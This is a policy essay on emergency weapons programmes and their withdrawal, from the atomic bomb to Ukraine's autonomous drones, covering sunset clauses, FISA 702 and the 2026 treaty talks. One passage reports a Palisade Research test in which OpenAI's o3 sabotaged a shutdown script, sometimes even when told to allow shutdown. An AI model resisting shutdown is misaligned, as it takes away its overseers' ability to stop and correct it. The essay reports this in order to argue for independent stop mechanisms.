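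By the autumn of 2026, the Drone Deals had led to many signed agreements but few exports, and Ukraine still tightly controlled the finished weapons. But even a few hundred samples can be important to a buyer that wants designs and lessons to use in its own factories.

### Combat footage as training data

Recognition software learns from labelled examples, and no other country has filmed as much drone warfare as Ukraine. In January 2026 Fedorov, the new defence minister, said Ukraine would let its allies train AI models on its combat data.

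DefenseScoop reported that Enabled Intelligence, a start-up in Virginia, had added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to its library for training military AI. The footage shows vehicles, aircraft and movement on the ground in different weather and terrain. The company has labelled it so that defence contractors can use it to develop automatic target recognition. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said the footage is valuable because it is real rather than simulated.

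The terms on which Ukraine shares the footage do not appear to be public. It matters whether Ukraine was paid, whether it can forbid certain uses, and whether a contractor may sell a model trained on the footage to a third country. Even under strict terms, if Ukraine demanded its footage back, a company could delete the files, but that would not remove what a model had already learned from them. Ukraine could protect the soldiers and positions shown in the raw footage by keeping it on its own servers and letting partners train there, but the partners would still leave with a trained model.

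Software trained on this war will also apply assumptions from the front line when armies use it elsewhere. Nearly everyone who moves near the front line is a soldier. A model trained to recognize military trucks in a treeless, largely evacuated strip of eastern Ukraine has few of the buses, market stalls and school runs of a city at peace in its training data. If an army uses the same software where nearly everyone is a civilian, the software could mistake civilians for soldiers.

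### What Ukraine could withdraw

A ceasefire would stop most of the attacks, though probably not the testing. Stockpiled drones would be easier to deal with than stockpiled mines, because armies use up small drones quickly, and their batteries and electronics age. If production stopped, the number of usable drones would fall without anyone destroying them.

Ukraine's rules already forbid autonomous weapons, but it would have to enforce them after a war in which commanders had good reasons to bend them. Inspectors could count drones, but they could not tell from the outside whether a drone locks on to a target a pilot has marked or looks for targets itself, and a software update could change one into the other overnight.

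Ukraine could hardly give up autonomous drones if a hostile Russia kept them, and Russia has tested them on a Ukrainian city. Ukraine's partners may have other reasons to keep the technology. Latvia's Drone Deal runs until 2036, and by then its manufacturers and army may want to keep the drones regardless of how the war has gone.

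## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Ukraine has yet to decide what to do with its autonomous drones in peacetime. In most of the other cases, the threat that justified the weapon has already ended or shrunk, but few of those governments took this as a reason to decide what to do with it.

| Case | Was the threat real? | What happened when it passed | Who else has the capability | How far withdrawal went |
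|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany had a programme, but it was far behind | Work continued, against Japan and then the Soviet Union | Eight other states | The United States gave up nothing; South Africa gave up its own bombs |
| Biological weapons | Hardly from Germany, yes from Japan | The American programme grew until 1969 | The Soviet Union and Iraq built them | The United States managed three parts of four |
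| Anti-personnel mines | Yes, from Russia | It has not passed | Russia and armed groups, throughout | Members managed three parts; five have left since 2025 |
| Armed drones | Yes, from al-Qaeda | The 2001 law stayed and the targets widened | At least 20 countries in all, and armed groups | Obama limited their use; his successor relaxed the limits |
| Loitering munitions | Yes, though Israel already had an answer | Israel sold the Harpy abroad | China, Iran, Russia, the United States and others | Washington stopped one upgrade for China |
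| Cyber tools and hacking models | Yes, but with no single emergency | No end date, so no review | Hackers in several countries; users of open-weight models | A patch stopped EternalBlue wherever people installed it |
| Project Maven | Yes, from Islamic State | The Pentagon gave it permanent funding | NATO | None, although two suppliers dropped out |
| Autonomous drones in Ukraine | Yes, from Russia | It has not passed | Russia has its own; allies are buying know-how | A rule forbids full autonomy, but outsiders can hardly check it |

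The threat was real in most of the cases and badly overestimated only in the two oldest. The capabilities built because of those overestimates lasted as long as the others. Better intelligence about Germany reached Groves and Eisenhower's staff in time, but it changed very little.

No capability in the table ended because the threat ended, though South Africa's came closest. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, De Klerk (1993) explained that the head of government had controlled the programme directly and that only ministers who needed to know about it had been told. When he took office in 1989, he judged the bombs superfluous and an obstacle to better foreign relations. He could settle the matter with a few colleagues, which nobody in Washington could have done in 1945, with several agencies and a huge workforce involved and a second enemy still fighting.

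### How withdrawal failed

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, partly disagree with the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Much of what designers know is tacit, meaning that they learn it through practice and could not write it all down. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, later engineers would have to do something close to inventing the weapon again. The history of Los Alamos supports this. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in *The Independent* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

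Still, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima with the help of a stolen design, so a determined government can quickly relearn how to build a weapon. The argument hardly applies to simpler weapons such as anti-personnel mines, which Finnish companies expect to start making again by 2028 after years without producing them. It does not apply to software at all, because a novice could run EternalBlue without the skill needed to create it.

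The main obstacle to withdrawing cyber tools, loitering munitions and armed drones was that others had copies. Deleting EternalBlue the day after its theft would not have stopped the NSA's exploit from spreading WannaCry. Washington blocked an upgrade to China's Harpy drones, but China owned the drones. By contrast, each new nuclear state had to build its own bomb, which is one reason there are only nine nuclear states.

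Project Maven and the American armed drones kept going mainly because an industry and a military service depend on them. Mitchell Reiss, a former State Department official, told Connecticut Public (2006) that "bureaucratic momentum" is one of the main reasons for nuclear programmes, because scientists get bigger budgets, people win promotion and the military likes the work. Ritchie (2023) makes a similar point about disarmament in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He treats a nuclear arsenal as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and argues that lasting disarmament has to take apart the whole network.

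Whether a weapon survives seems to depend more on whether the armed services want it than on whether its developers do. American germ weapons had devoted developers and supporters in Congress, but no commander wanted them, and the United States gave them up. The armed Firebee of 1971 disappeared for the same reason. Withdrawal was also easier when other work was ready for the people and plants. South Africa planned to use the uranium from its bombs to make medical isotopes, much as the Americans converted part of Fort Detrick to cancer research.

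The 2001 authorization for the use of force is the clearest legal permission without an end date, and the memorandum that created Maven had none either. Setting an end date does not guarantee that a measure ends, as the American law on national emergencies shows. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, the journalist Becky Little reports. Congress ended all four in 1976 and made new ones lapse after a year unless the president renews them. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number at 48. Presidents have renewed the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 ever since, most recently in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

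A sunset clause is much more useful when the officials who use a power cannot renew it themselves. Some American surveillance powers from the years after September 11 had end dates that only Congress could extend. Congress extended them in 2015, but they expired on 15 March 2020. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report, notes that exceptions keep them usable in older investigations. The NSA had already suspended its collection of phone records under these powers in early 2019, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

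Bans, by contrast, can be too easy to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined a group of arms and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none names the conditions under which the whole agreement would become void. They mostly provide a way for one state to withdraw. A member can therefore leave a ban with a few months' notice, while the 2001 authorization stays in force until Congress votes to end it.

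Even so, permission was probably the weakest of the five obstacles, since the government did without the 2001 law when it began sinking boats.

The strongest obstacle to withdrawal was an adversary that also had the weapon and had built its plans around it. Finland is the best evidence, because it returned to mines in response to Russia after it had destroyed its stock, repealed its permission for them and closed down production. No branch of its army depended on mines. Its engineers still knew how to make them, but for years nobody had asked them to.

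The United States also faced an armed rival in the Soviet Union, which had a germ weapons programme, but it did not resume its own because it could rely on nuclear weapons. An armed rival therefore prevents withdrawal mainly when the government sees no substitute for the weapon. Truman saw no substitute for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and Ukraine is likely to see none for autonomous drones after a ceasefire. Software is the exception, because criminals would still have had EternalBlue even if every government had agreed to give it up.

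### What the successful withdrawals had in common

The American renunciation of germ weapons, South Africa's nuclear disarmament, and the first quarter-century of the mine ban are the withdrawals that worked, either fully or for a time. Five conditions recur among them: the weapon had low military value, a substitute existed, few countries could make it, others could see the stockpile, and other countries joined the ban. No case met all five. For example, Western governments could not see the Soviet germ weapons stockpile for years, and dozens of countries could make mines.

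South Africa's bombs had unusually little military value. Reiss observed that the country had few external enemies to aim them at, and that its black and white populations lived too close together for the government to use them at home. Low military value also explains much of the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the low strategic value of both biological and chemical weapons made restraint easier.

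In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) list a larger sample of 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They count an attempt as a success if states showed restraint in developing, producing, deploying or using the weapon. They judged that 25 attempts succeeded or generally succeeded, six failed outright, six were short-lived or later collapsed, and seven had mixed or unknown results.

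That is a better record than the eight cases would suggest. But most of the 25 successes stopped states from doing something they had not yet done, such as putting weapons on the moon or nuclear weapons on the seabed. Only about six made armies scrap or withdraw what they already had:

- the German sawback bayonet of the First World War
- strategic nuclear launchers
- biological weapons
- chemical weapons
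- anti-personnel mines
- cluster munitions

Three of those six have lost members or expired since the survey came out. Five countries have left the mine ban, Lithuania left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, and New START has expired. Scharre and Lamberth had anticipated the trouble over mines. They noted that in 2014 Finland and Ukraine had raised the idea of leaving the mine ban, and they found this understandable.

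On most points the survey supports the list of conditions. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor in whether states want a limit, though they reject the idea that only useless weapons can be banned. Having a substitute also helps. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle them briefly. Having few makers made the American-Soviet treaties possible despite their complicated rules, but three of those limits, on missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe, broke down after the Cold War. Worries about third countries such as North Korea, Iran and China contributed to the first two breakdowns.

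Visibility is harder to arrange than the list implies, because the openness that reassures a rival about compliance can also reveal where to strike. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the journal version of the survey, quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this point. Stalin would have faced this problem if he had admitted Baruch's inspectors.

The survey also shows that simple limits tend to hold better, which the cases alone would not have revealed. The rule "no gas" held fairly well. Rules that let submarines and bombers attack some targets and not others collapsed once a war made them inconvenient. The 1980 rules on where armies could lay mines also failed, and the complete ban of 1997 did much better. Ukraine's requirement that a person verify each target restricts how a weapon is used, and such rules have a poorer record than bans.

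Chemical weapons are a useful test because they fit the list badly. They have some military value, because they force soldiers to wear gas masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. Many countries could make them, yet nearly all have given them up. Scharre and Lamberth remark that if military value decided everything, far more armies would use them.

At first, fear of reprisal did much to deter governments from using chemical weapons. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but did not use it against powers that could retaliate in kind, and Bashar al-Assad later gassed Syrians who could not retaliate. Countries that have disarmed can't retaliate in kind, so the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspections of declared plants instead. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspections. The history of chemical weapons suggests that governments can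 give up a moderately useful weapon if they can check on one another. This took decades in the United States, which destroyed the last of its stock 54 years after Nixon decided to keep it.

The number of makers seems to be the least important of the five conditions, because mines and chemical weapons both had many makers and the bans on them still took hold.

### Programmes that ended quietly

All eight cases are well known, and a weapon that causes trouble for decades is easier to remember than a cancelled one. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, makes this argument about technology in general in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His examples include the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, American weather modification in the Vietnam War, and Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He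 suspects that there are more abandoned projects than we know of, because they leave few records.

Some of these examples prove little. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were expensive and dangerous, so dropping them does not show that an air force could give up a useful weapon. Maas anticipates this objection, warning that people tend to assume afterwards that whatever a government gave up could never have worked.

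Nuclear weapons give a fairer count because they are known to work. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. About two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never acquired it. Of the ten that did, only South Africa has given it up.

Not all of the 21 countries that stopped short chose to. Iraq's programme ended under international inspection after the country lost a war. Others stopped after a change of regime. The Washington Institute's *The Prospects for Nuclear 'Roll Back' in Iran* (2004) notes that Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes when civilians replaced military rulers. But even if we assume that many were forced to stop, the gap between two thirds and one tenth is large.

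Many emergency programmes do end, usually before they produce a working weapon. Adding the ones that ended quietly would correct the impression that such programmes never end, but it would not make it look any easier to give up a weapon that an army already has and wants.

### Would the capability have come anyway?

If a capability would have been developed without the emergency, its long life is little evidence about the effects of emergencies. Whether it would have been differs from case to case, and these judgements are rough.

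| Case | What the emergency did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Caused the bomb of 1945, hastened later ones | Few governments would have paid for it in peacetime |
| Biological weapons | Caused the American programme | The services showed little interest in the weapons |
| Anti-personnel mines | Caused their return | Finland had kept to the ban for over a decade |
| Armed drones | Excused their use | The Air Force had armed the Predator before September 11 |
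| Loitering munitions | Hastened the Harpy slightly | Cheap engines and satellite navigation were coming anyway |
| Cyber tools and hacking models | Excused secrecy and haste | Spies always want exploits; rival models came within weeks |
| Project Maven | Mostly excused it | The Pentagon's stated aim was to stay ahead of rival powers |
| Autonomous drones in Ukraine | Hastened them, probably by years | The chips and software were on sale, but not the pressure to use them |

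People call the bomb inevitable more often than any of the other cases. Its science probably was inevitable. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept fission secret, Americans would have found it within weeks. The weapon was less certain. According to Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, the American Uranium Committee had decided by early 1941 that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely soon. A British committee then concluded that they would be much easier to build, and sent a physicist to make sure Washington understood. Wellerstein thinks that without this British intervention, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

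Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* adds that American strategy gave priority to defeating Germany, so officials would have rejected any project this expensive that did not help to do so. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) calls the war something of a natural experiment, since all five major powers tried to build an atomic bomb. Only the Americans, with British help, finished one before the war ended. All five knew about fission, so the difference lay largely in money, industry and conviction.

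Past predictions that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread are a further reason for caution. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a review of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, in which the great majority of studies expected the weapons to keep spreading to new countries whatever anyone did. Scharre and Lamberth write that many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* attributes the smaller actual number mostly to a political climate that the United States created, while Scharre and Lamberth stress how hard the weapons are to build. On either account, the forecasters correctly expected that other countries could learn to make the bomb but overestimated how many would.

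Armed drones and Maven did not prove easier to give up than the other capabilities, even though the emergency merely excused them and the government had less need of them in the first place. By the time al-Qaeda and Islamic State had weakened, the Air Force was flying the Reaper and every regional command was using Maven, and neither depended on the original enemy any longer.

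## What the cases imply for building autonomous AI in wartime

An invaded country that builds autonomous weapons has a stronger justification than most of the governments in the eight cases. Russia is trying to subdue Ukraine now, whereas Germany in late 1944 was not close to building an atomic bomb. A Ukrainian drone that attacks tanks or intercepts Shahed drones is also easier to justify than the bombing of German cities, because its intended targets are lawful. The dispute is over whether software should make the final choice to attack and what happens to the technology after the war.

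### The argument for building

Andrew Hoskins expects a country in mortal danger to use whatever it has, and it would be hard to ask Ukrainians to risk losing the war so that a weapon will be easier to regulate in 2040.

Rivals add to the pressure. According to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, one official told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent to develop military AI and more urgent to work on using it responsibly. In both of Jervis's games, a country that gives up autonomous drones while its enemy keeps them gets the worst outcome.

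The American government also argues on humanitarian grounds that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can help armies obey the laws of war and "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities" (working paper of 4 November, quoted in Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). An army whose drones cannot get through jamming may well shell a target instead, and shells are usually less accurate.

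The argument is strongest for defence against drones. If 300 attack drones cross a region in an hour and each interception takes a pilot ten minutes, one pilot can attempt six, so the region needs at least 50 trained pilots on duty every night, even if none of them misses. If software flew the interceptors and one person supervised five at a time, ten people could do the same work. Each target would get about two minutes of a person's attention instead of ten, but an attack drone has nobody on board, and the alternative may be to let it hit an apartment block.

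### The argument about a weapon's whole life

Few critics of autonomous weapons deny that an invaded country may defend itself. They want governments to answer for a weapon from its design to its disposal, not only for its use in the present war. Human Rights Watch comes closest to this position in the treaty talks. Its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked governments to give rules on preventing harm throughout a weapon's lifecycle the same weight as the other rules. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

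The history of emergency weapons supports the critics. People deciding in an emergency weigh the lives they can save this year, while much of the later harm falls on others. The patients whose operations British hospitals cancelled in 2017 had no say in the NSA's decision to keep EternalBlue.

The need to survive a war may justify building such a system, but the government still has to decide on what terms. Some useful conditions would barely slow the work during the war. In 1942, Roosevelt could have ordered that the bomb project would need fresh approval once intelligence ruled out a German bomb, and the order would not have delayed the research. He would then have had to decide whether to continue, though he might well have approved the project again for use against Japan.

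Some conditions, such as long trials before the army may use a weapon, slow a defender down. A government in danger can reasonably refuse a condition that would lead to deaths now. It has no such excuse for refusing an end date or a clause about exports, because these take effect later.

### What AI changes

Russia needed Iranian help and a factory to make its own Shaheds, whereas anyone with the file of a trained AI model can copy it in minutes for almost nothing. The drone that carries the model still has to come from a factory, but small drones and suitable computers are sold openly. The scarce requirement used to be the skill to write good recognition software, and someone with a copied model doesn't need that skill.

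Deleting combat footage does not change a model already trained on it. Researchers are working on ways to remove the effects of specific data from a trained model, but the dependable remedy is to train a new model without that data, which an ally that has paid for a good model has little reason to do.

The same AI model can serve many purposes. The Harpy's maker had to add a camera before the next version could attack a bus, but the Pentagon and the freelancers in Russia could use Claude for different work without changing it. This makes a ban harder to write. Diplomats could define an anti-personnel mine in a sentence, but they cannot define a dangerous model by its purpose, because its users choose the purpose.

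An open-weight model cannot be recalled, but the maker of a hosted model can switch off a user's access in seconds. Suppliers of earlier weapons could not do this. The CIA had to buy back its Stinger missiles, and Israel could not remotely disable China's Harpy drones.

Keeping the model on a server does little for an attack drone, which must carry its model on board to keep working when it loses its radio link. Anyone who recovers a drone that failed to explode may get the model too, as Ukrainian investigators did with the unencrypted Russian code.

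In the earlier cases, people and institutions resisted withdrawal, but the weapons themselves could not. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, might act to avoid being stopped before it finishes. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that tests AI models, gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

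That test was artificial and the model is now old, and training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles could produce the same result without any wish to survive. For a weapon, the reason hardly matters. A small interceptor that flies for a few minutes has little chance to resist being stopped, but software that directs thousands of drones or defends a military network might be able to. The army needs a way to stop such software that works without the software's cooperation, such as a separate circuit or a network connection that the agent cannot control.

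### Hosted access and suppliers' limits

The Shadow Brokers could release EternalBlue publicly because a stolen copy worked on its own. A thief who steals the password to a hosted model gets only the model's output, and only until the owner notices and closes the account. Hosting would therefore contain a theft like the one from the NSA, provided that nobody stole the model itself. Any exploits a user had already obtained would still work after the account closed.

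Hosting also loses much of its value within months, once open-weight models catch up. Project Glasswing used such a delay to repair software, but a delay helps less with weapons because defenders cannot protect a truck with a software patch.

Whoever hosts a model also controls whether it can be shut down. When the Pentagon ran Claude on its own classified networks, Anthropic could no longer turn it off. An army will usually insist on hosting the model itself, with good reason, because a foreign or commercial owner should not be able to disable its systems in a war. But then nobody outside the government can withdraw the model.

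Suppliers can also limit use by contract, but Maven continued without Google and Anthropic. A government that wanted a lasting limit could write it into its own contracts so that changing suppliers would not remove it.

### Expiry dates, targets and areas

A weapon's software can contain an expiry date, after which the weapon stops working unless its owner enters a new code. The nearest precedent is the self-deactivating mine, whose countdown starts only when soldiers arm it. A software countdown could start at manufacture, so it would also apply to weapons in storage.

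Expiry codes would have given Israel leverage over China's Harpys. They would not have stopped Chinese engineers from taking a Harpy apart and building something similar. Anyone who steals the software's full code can delete the expiry date, and the date doesn't restrain an owner who renews it every year.

Buyers have a serious objection to weapons that need a foreign government's code to keep working: if the seller changes sides or its office burns down, the buyer's air defence stops. Judge Katsas's worry about overly constrained models applies even more to such weapons. A small state next to Russia would be foolish to accept them without some protection, such as codes that last several years or a neutral body that holds spares, but both weaken the control. Expiry dates are easier to accept on a government's own weapons, with its parliament in charge of the codes.

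Most people tolerated the Harpy mainly because its targets and areas of use were limited. A similar limit on a camera drone would forbid people as targets, or forbid use in cities. Such a limit would have ruled out the Russian drone strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, though Russia is unlikely to have accepted the limit. It would not have stopped the Shaheds that hit power stations, because their operators choose the targets.

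Scharre and Lamberth's survey gives little reason to trust such limits in a war, and limits set in software are weaker still because a commander can lift them overnight. Hardware can help, since an interceptor too small to do much damage to a vehicle is a poor strike weapon whatever its software allows.

### Export and data terms

Israel's original contract with China could have specified who was allowed to upgrade the Harpy drones, which would probably have prevented most of the later dispute with Washington. Contract terms could not have stopped China from copying the drones, just as American export limits could not stop Jordan from buying armed drones elsewhere.

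Export terms therefore matter most while a country is one of very few sellers, as Ukraine is now. Ukraine has more experience with cheap autonomous interceptors than almost anyone, so a buyer facing Shaheds may accept conditions that it would refuse in 2030. The most valuable condition would be a right to halt production in the buyer's own factory, which would have given Iran leverage over Russia's Shahed factory.

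Terms on data have to apply before training starts. If a partner trains a model on Ukrainian footage and takes it home, a ban on resale depends on the partner's honesty, because a buyer can rarely tell from a finished model what footage it was trained on. If Ukraine keeps the model and gives partners access through its own servers, it can later withdraw that access. This arrangement works for analysing video after a battle but not for guiding a drone.

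### Sunset clauses and Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is an eighteen-year example of a law with an end date. It allowed American intelligence agencies to collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an automatic repeal date, and every renewal set a new one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

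In April 2024, Congress renewed FISA 702 for two years. When the renewal was about to expire, Congress could not agree on a replacement and passed a stopgap to 30 April 2026, as Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities* reports. It then extended the deadline to 12 June, when the law lapsed.

Collection continued after the repeal because existing approvals were still valid. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law's transition rules keep every existing approval and order in force until it expires. A special court approves the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time, and it did so on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. The agencies can therefore go on collecting until March 2027, nine months after the repeal. Yahoo tested this kind of rule in 2008 by refusing an order after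 an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and the court held that the order was still valid.

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that it was still unsettled on 18 November whether Congress would attach an extension to its annual defence bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want a renewal before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. He and others want the agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications.

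Because the law had end dates, Congress had to return to it every few years, and it made most of its changes in the renewals. In 2024 it wrote into law the FBI's own approval procedures for searching Americans' data. By the FBI's count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI's internal rules account for part of the drop, but they would have been easier to relax if Congress had not been due to look at them again.

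The agencies also had eighteen years to come to depend on the power. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026), and the agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. Six days before the law lapsed, two senior Republican senators asked the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Presidents have similarly turned to Article II when the 2001 authorization did not suit them.

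A repeal date in the 2001 authorization would have forced Congress to vote on extending the war to Islamic State and to each new group. Congress would probably have agreed, perhaps with conditions, and the date would not have stopped the boat strikes. For autonomous weapons, the effect of an expiry date would depend on the transition rules. If a law permitting them lapses but leaves existing contracts and licences in force, a ten-year export agreement signed the day before will run for ten more years.

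### The treaty talks of November 2026

Unlike a national sunset clause, a treaty could bind other countries. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a review conference that began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the members had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

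On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" one.

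Opponents had already shaped the report that an expert group finished in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for cutting the report's references to design and development. The final version also lost the passages on predictability, reliability and traceability. The cuts to design and development matter to the argument about a weapon's whole life, because a treaty that covers only use would not restrict a programme until its first attack.

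Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed task shrank during the conference.

| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mostly restates existing law |
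| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and its members will decide only at the end whether the result should be binding.

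Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that any new text must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. In its November paper, it added that governments can adopt and revise non-binding rules faster as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and it proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that military powers also have a less public reason, the fear that rules would reduce their battlefield advantage.

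This argument is partly right. An interceptor or a weapon that hunts radars need not be indiscriminate. The mine ban did create separate rules for members and for non-members such as Russia, which is why five countries bordering Russia or its allies left it. Members also destroyed millions of mines without waiting for Russia. The case for quick, voluntary rules is weaker, because a country can drop a voluntary promise as quickly as it can revise one. In 2024 the United States was one of about 60 countries that endorsed a voluntary "blueprint for action" on military AI, and in 2026 it declined to join the next declaration.

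Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the new task "a significant step forward" in a government release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross had urged governments midweek to act now, in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), and afterwards regretted that they had not agreed on clear and immediate negotiations. The Red Cross assessment seems more accurate, since Russia and the United States can still block any binding text in 2028.

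Supporters of a treaty could instead use Article 8 of the convention, under which the UN secretary-general must call a negotiating conference if a majority of the members, at least 65, agree to a state's written proposal (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Governments could also negotiate outside the convention, as Canada and its partners did over mines in 1997. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so a treaty of this kind would not have stopped the strike in Zaporizhzhia. It might still determine what most countries buy, build and sell, as the mine ban did for a quarter of a century.

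### A hypothetical interceptor programme

Suppose a neighbour launches 200 attack drones a night at a country, and the government plans an interceptor that finds and rams them without a pilot. This is about the strongest case for autonomy there is. The government could set these conditions before it signs the first contract.

| Subject | Condition | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the emergency | If fewer than ten attack drones arrive in each of six successive months, parliament must vote on the programme | Nobody had to act on the news that Germany had no bomb |
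| Permission | A law that lapses every year, along with the contracts and licences under it | Section 702 outlived its own repeal |
| Target and area | Pilotless aircraft only, in airspace closed to civil flights | The Harpy's narrow list of targets |
| Inspection | An outside body compares the software in randomly chosen drones with the approved version | Outsiders can hardly check Ukraine's rule |
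| Expiry | The software stops a year after manufacture unless parliament renews the codes | Self-deactivating mines |
| Exports | Finished interceptors only; a foreign factory only with a right to halt it | Russia's own Shahed factory |
| Footage | Training takes place on the government's servers, and partners do not take models home | A model keeps what it has learned |
| Factories | A plan for other work when orders stop | The cancer centre at Fort Detrick |

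The airspace is closed for safety as much as for withdrawal. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for an attack drone once in 10,000 launches, it would do so about every seven weeks at 200 launches a night. Keeping civil flights away reduces the chances for such a mistake. A supervisor who can halt every interceptor at once, through a channel separate from the targeting software, limits the damage when something else goes wrong.

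Supervisors also need a reason to use that power. Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that an operator who disagrees with the software and turns out to be right usually changes nothing. The programme could record every such disagreement, and engineers could review it and make a correction if the operator was right.

Most of these conditions would burden the defenders little during the war. Inspection would take some staff and might delay an update by days, but the government could let urgent updates through and inspect them afterwards. Restricting exports, however, would cost money. If foreign orders were paying for the factories, the finance ministry would argue against the restriction every year, and would have a reasonable case.

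Suppose a ceasefire holds with 12,000 interceptors in the warehouses. After six quiet months parliament has to vote. If it does nothing, the permission lapses and every interceptor stops working within a year of leaving the factory. If the neighbour is building more attack drones behind the ceasefire line, parliament will probably renew the permission, and it should. A threatened country can stay armed under these conditions, but the people who want to keep the programme have to ask for it in public, with the past year's figures in front of them.

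Some things would escape these controls. The neighbour would have recovered fallen interceptors and could have copied their software without the expiry date. The engineers would know how to build the next version, and a hostile majority in parliament could repeal every condition at once. A secret version with a different list of targets is the hardest problem, because inspectors can compare only the drones they know about. The government should therefore decide before the first contract whether inspectors may enter any plant that makes the airframe, as chemical weapons inspectors may enter declared plants. By the second year the manufacturer will have trade secrets and foreign customers to protect, which will give it a reason to refuse.
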